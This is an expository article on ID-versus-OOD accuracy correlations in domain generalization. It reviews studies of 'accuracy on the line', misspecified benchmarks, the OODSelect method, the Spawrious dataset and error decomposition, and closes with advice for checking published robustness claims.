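In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. In each experiment, they trained many models on one distribution, tested them on held-out data from that distribution and on a shifted test set, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. On most shifts the points fell close to a straight line, usually well below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal.

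Both axes use the *probit* scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If a line passes through the origin with a slope of 0.7, models with ID accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% have OOD accuracies of about 72%, 82% and 88%.

The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in probit-scaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

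| Trained on | Tested on | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
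| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's hyperparameters, training it longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it. Pretraining on ImageNet also kept models on the same line for CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW, but produced a different line for iWildCam.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, networks with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% on the new hospital, and averaging each model over ten runs didn't remove the variation. When the shift was Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

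A simple model in the same paper helps explain both the line and its limits. There are two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and the inputs of each class have a normal distribution with mean $\mu y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift changes $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, this gives

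$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The first term gives the line, and the second gives a model's distance from it. In $d$ dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to $\theta$, so the second term is only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size and every model lies near the line. This argument requires $\Delta$ to be independent of the classifiers. That independence fails when a spurious correlation breaks, because the shift points against a feature that training encouraged the models to use. The second term can then be large, and it will be most negative for the models that rely on that feature most.

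### How a shortcut can look robust

Miller and colleagues wrote that improving ID accuracy reliably improved OOD accuracy on the shifts where they found a linear relationship between the two, but they left open whether this was the only or best way to do so. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that researchers have often gone further, taking the pattern as evidence that features which raise ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy are uncommon in practice. If so, ordinary training that improves ID accuracy would be enough, without special methods for removing spurious correlations.

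A classifier's OOD accuracy may not show whether it relies on a spurious feature. For example, a two-class task might have a true feature that agrees with the label 85% of the time in every domain, and a spurious feature that agrees with it 95% of the time in training. If the two features err independently, a classifier that sees both does best in training by following the spurious one whenever they disagree. Its OOD accuracy then depends on how often the spurious feature agrees with the label in the target domain.

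| Spurious feature right in the target | Model using the true feature | Model using the spurious feature | Which looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 90% | Spurious |
| 85% | 85% | 85% | Neither |
| 60% | 85% | 60% | True |

Suppose a model that ignores the spurious feature is 85% accurate. A model that relies on that feature will score lower only if the feature's accuracy falls below 85% on the test. If the feature's accuracy falls from 95% in training to 90% on the test, the distribution has shifted and the model that relies on it gets worse, but it still outscores the model that ignores it.

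The same numbers can produce accuracy on the line. Suppose several models follow the spurious feature on a share $s$ of the examples and the true one on the rest, with a different $s$ for each model. If the spurious feature is right $r$ percent of the time in the target, their accuracies in percent are

$$A_{\text{ID}} = 85 + 10s, \qquad A_{\text{OOD}} = 85 + (r-85)s = 85 + \frac{r-85}{10}\,(A_{\text{ID}} - 85).$$

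At $r = 90$ the models lie on a line with slope 0.5, and those that rely most on the shortcut are at the top. A rising line is therefore compatible with heavy reliance on a spurious feature. At $r = 60$ the slope is −2.5.

### When a benchmark can detect the shortcut

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this argument. It establishes conditions under which a shift can reliably show whether a model relies on spurious correlations, and shows that a benchmark meeting them should not have a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. It calls a benchmark *misspecified* if its shifts in spurious correlations don't meaningfully affect OOD accuracy. An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024),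 gives one condition in words: the link between the non-causal features and the label must reverse in the target, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. The fall to 60% in the example is the second kind of change, since the feature is still right more often than wrong.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then examined commonly used benchmarks and found accuracy on the line in most of them. The audit covered image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and the text dataset CivilComments, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). In a misspecified benchmark, a model that uses every correlation in the training data still generalizes well. This offers another explanation for ERM's strong results in DomainBed, because a method that discards unstable features can't gain much on targets where those features still work.

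Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues measured the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy for individual targets. It was 0.81 for the PACS sketches, 0.89 for camera L46 in Terra Incognita, 0.98 for CivilComments, and 0.85 for chest X-rays from a hospital outside the training data. For two Camelyon17 hospitals it was 0.99 and 0.80. Miller and colleagues found scatter on Camelyon17, but the two papers evidently tested on different hospitals, since these two contributed 129,838 and 146,722 patches and the official WILDS target has 85,054.

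The clearest suitable tests are datasets in which researchers set the spurious correlation themselves. When the 10% domain of Colored MNIST is the target, colour is a far worse guide to the label than shape, and in OoD-Bench's CelebA task, sex no longer predicts hair colour in the test data.

"Accuracy on the line" also means different things in different papers. Most of the lines that Miller and colleagues call precise have an $R^2$ above 0.9. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues use "accuracy on the line" for any correlation above 0.3, or an $R^2$ above 0.09.

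Training and target accuracy can be positively correlated across models even on a test that exposes the shortcut. Suppose four models use the true feature and score 55%, 65%, 75% and 85% in both domains, while a fifth uses the spurious feature and scores 95% in training and 60% in the target. The fifth model's accuracy drops by 35 points, yet the correlation across all five is 0.39 because the other four differ in quality. The correlation therefore depends on which models the researcher includes.

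A negative correlation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy does not prove that a spurious feature is responsible. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to produce one. Larger datasets don't solve the problem and may make it worse.

### The case for the existing benchmarks

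A defender of the existing benchmarks could reply that they still measure accuracy under the shifts they contain. A company that will use its model on data like the target needs to know the model's accuracy there, whatever features produce it. And if a feature keeps predicting the label everywhere people use the model, relying on it does no harm. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues mention a related view from earlier work, that a correlation that holds in aggregate isn't spurious.

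This is a good defence of the claim that a model works on a particular target, but it doesn't support the further claim that the model has avoided shortcuts. The difference can matter even when the average score stays high. Stanford HAI gives the example of a model trained to detect a collapsed lung on X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as a treatment after the diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a cue. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 patients with a collapsed lung, and 80 of them already have tubes. A model that relies only on tubes finds 80% of the cases at both hospitals, so its detection rate doesn't drop at the second. But at each hospital it misses all 20 untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

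It is unclear how often harmful reversals occur in deployment. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found inverse correlations on several real datasets, so they aren't confined to theoretical worst cases. But researchers choose benchmark datasets partly for the size of the drop in accuracy, so a count of such datasets doesn't show how common reversals are in deployment.

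### Searching for hidden reversals with OODSelect

The chest-tube example suggests looking for groups within the target on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. Usually nobody has labelled these groups. *OODSelect*, the method of Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, searches for them using only the models' right and wrong answers:

1. Train a large number of models on the source domains, with different architectures, pretraining and hyperparameters. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 per dataset.
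2. Record each model's ID accuracy and which target examples it gets right.
3. Fix a subset size $S$ and give every target example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1. Use gradient descent to minimize

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(A_{\text{ID}},\, A_{\text{OOD}}^{s}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2,$$

where $A_{\text{OOD}}^{s}$ is accuracy on the weighted examples and both accuracies are on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total weight close to $S$.

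4. Measure the correlation on the selected examples using other models. The search uses 60% of the models, 20% serve to choose the best selection, and the final result comes from the remaining 20%.

The table shows the largest of the subsets that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues list with a correlation of −0.3 or below. The last column uses the models' ranks instead of their accuracies, so a few unusual models affect it less.

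| Target | Subset | Share of target | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, larger hospital | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Camelyon17, smaller hospital | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, L46 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |

In the most striking result, models were trained on four collections of X-rays and tested on a fifth. On about three quarters of the fifth collection's images, models with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy, with a correlation of −0.60. On a subset of 50,000 images, 70% of that collection, the correlation was −0.83. On PACS, the largest subset with this pattern had only 250 of the 3,929 sketches, and Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues caution that a selection this small may not be informative.

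They report that using rank correlations doesn't change their conclusions, but it does for the larger Camelyon17 hospital. There the rank correlation is positive for every subset of 20,000 patches or more, so a few unusual models probably produce the negative figure in the table. The largest subset with a clearly negative correlation on both measures has 15,000 patches, or 10% of the hospital's data.

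Testing on held-out models is the main safeguard against selecting noise, because a subset that suited only the models used in the search would probably not give the same result for others. Random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation (0.84 for the X-rays). As a stricter check, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues assigned each architecture family entirely to either the search or the final test. This changed the strength of the correlation on the X-rays but not the conclusion.

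To check that OODSelect wasn't just finding hard images, another control used the examples that the most models got wrong. Their correlation was usually near zero, but two X-ray results weaken this evidence. The correlation was exactly 0.00 for the 1,000 hardest X-rays, probably because no model got any of them right, which left no variation to correlate. For the 5,000 hardest it was −0.40, so difficulty may account for some of the effect.

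The size of a subset with a negative correlation can also exaggerate the failure, because the better models may still get most of its images right. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 images right and model B gets 70. Both get the same 60 right, so 20 images are right only for A and 10 only for B. Removing 11 of A's 20 leaves 89 images, of which A gets 69 right and B gets 70. B now scores higher on 89% of the data, although A is better on the whole set.

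The results from the held-out models show that the failures are systematic. Identifying their cause takes separate evidence, since wrong labels in the target could have the same effect, because the better a model reads X-rays, the more often it would disagree with a wrong label. Among the X-rays, 39% of the subset and 38% of the whole target were labelled "No Finding", so OODSelect hadn't simply picked one class. The label "Pleural Other" was more common in the subset (68% compared with 61%), a significant difference but too small to identify a shortcut. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also had AI models describe the selected images, but they acknowledge that this approach didn't give consistent results. For PACS, where every target image is a sketch, the descriptions included "extreme weather conditions".

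### A benchmark with a known shortcut

With generated images, researchers don't have to work out the shortcut afterwards. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) contains 152,064 realistic pictures, made with Stable Diffusion, of four dog breeds on six backgrounds, such as beach, jungle and snow. Models have to name the breed under two kinds of shift, each at three levels of difficulty.

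- *One-to-one:* each breed has its own background in 97% of its pictures in one source domain and 87% in the other. The remaining pictures have a background that all breeds share. At test, every breed appears on a new background, nearly always one that belonged to another breed in training.
- *Many-to-many:* two breeds appear only on one pair of backgrounds in training, and the other two only on another pair. At test, the pairs swap.

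In the hard one-to-one split, a classifier that relied entirely on the background would be right more than 90% of the time in training but always wrong on the test data, so this split easily meets the condition in the two-feature example. The table gives accuracy with ResNet-50. CausIRL and MMD-AAE, like CORAL, match features across domains.

| Method | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, hard | Average of all six |
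|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.3 | 58.7 | 70.2 |
| GroupDRO | 77.0 | 60.9 | 72.6 |
| IRM | 74.9 | 60.9 | 71.9 |
| CORAL | 79.7 | 68.0 | 77.5 |
| CausIRL | 80.4 | 68.9 | 77.2 |
| MMD-AAE | 72.7 | 54.4 | 70.2 |

Every method reached 98% to 99% ID accuracy, so ID accuracy barely helps to choose between them here. CORAL leads ERM by 7.3 points and has a similar lead with ResNet-18, whereas its lead in the later DomainBed results is 0.9 points. The larger lead here fits the argument that misspecified benchmarks hide the benefit of removing spurious correlations. MMD-AAE is less consistent. It was the best method with ResNet-18 but no better than ERM with ResNet-50.

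Some of CORAL's lead may come from the design of the experiment. Lynch and colleagues used ERM's results to decide which splits were hard, which puts ERM at a disadvantage on them. They also gave the other methods ten extra trials to tune their own settings. The paper's error margins, which appear to be printed as fractions, are as large as nine points.

The many-to-many shift is usually harder, possibly because each pair of breeds appears only on its own pair of backgrounds in both source domains. Comparing the domains therefore can't show that the link between the pairs is spurious, just as domain labels don't help when cows stand on grass equally often in every country.

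Lynch and colleagues also examined ERM's mistakes. In the hard one-to-one split, the test dachshunds stand in snow, where most of the training Labradors stood, and ERM's most common mistake was to classify a dachshund as a Labrador. This is more direct evidence of a shortcut than a low score, which could have many causes. The benchmark's main limitations are that its images are artificial and all its shortcuts are backgrounds.

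### Splitting the error into causes

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022), separate some of these causes by treating a network as a feature extractor followed by a linear classifier. They measure four errors, here with invented values:

| Error | Example | Increase over the row above | Name of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E_0$: the network on the source domains | 5% | 5 | Training set underfitting |
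| $E_1$: the best linear classifier for the target, using the network's features | 8% | 3 | Test set inseparability |
| $E_2$: on the target, the linear classifier that is best for sources and target together | 12% | 4 | Training-test misalignment |
| $E_3$: the network on the target | 30% | 18 | Classifier non-invariance |

The four increases add up to the test error:

$$E_3 = E_0 + (E_1 - E_0) + (E_2 - E_1) + (E_3 - E_2).$$

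In the example, most of the error comes from the final classifier. A classifier using the same features could work on both the source and test domains, but training on the sources didn't find it. Reliance on a spurious feature can produce this pattern. If test set inseparability were the largest part of the error, the features would lack the necessary information, and a new classifier couldn't fix the problem.

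Galstyan and colleagues found different patterns on two datasets. One was a version of Colored MNIST with three digits, in which each domain gives each digit a new colour. Most algorithms fitted the source domains well and kept the classes separable in unseen domains, but their error rates there were above 80%, worse than guessing among the three digits. The errors came from the classifier and from misalignment between the representations of source and unseen domains. Separable classes don't prove that the networks had learned shape, because colour also identifies every digit within a single domain.

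On Camelyon17, inseparability was the largest part of the error for the networks that performed well. As training made the hospitals' features more alike, the features of unseen hospitals became less useful. Galstyan and colleagues therefore froze the features of a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels on ImageNet and trained only the classifier. ERM's error on the test hospital fell from 28.7% to 7.7%. They also changed the backbone and the pretraining, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. But it supports the earlier suspicion that pretraining explains most of the gap between ERM's Camelyon17 scores in WILDS and OoD-Bench.

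The decomposition needs labelled target data, so researchers can use it to diagnose a failure after a test, but using it to choose a model would be oracle selection.

### Checking a published score

A reader can test a claim about spurious correlations in several ways, most of which need only the published results or the dataset's labels.

- *Count how often the suspected shortcut works.* Compare its agreement with the label in the target with the accuracy of a model that can't use it. If the shortcut does as well or better, a high score is no evidence that the model avoids it.
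- *Plot ID accuracy against OOD accuracy* for all the models in the table. If they lie close to a rising line, the OOD ranking adds little to the ID ranking. A small table can't settle this: with 20 models, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.55 to 0.92.
- *Look for scores by group*, such as X-rays with and without a chest tube. Stanford HAI also warns that averages over datasets can hide important differences.
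- *See which wrong answers the model gives.* If it tends to confuse a class with whichever class had the same background in training, it is probably using the background.
- *Check how the researchers selected the model.* Teney and colleagues point out that where ID and OOD accuracy are inversely related, selecting by ID accuracy will miss the models that perform best on the target.
- *Compare the claim with the dataset.* Good results on PACS sketches support a claim about sketches. A claim that a method removes spurious correlations also needs a test in which following the correlation lowers the score.
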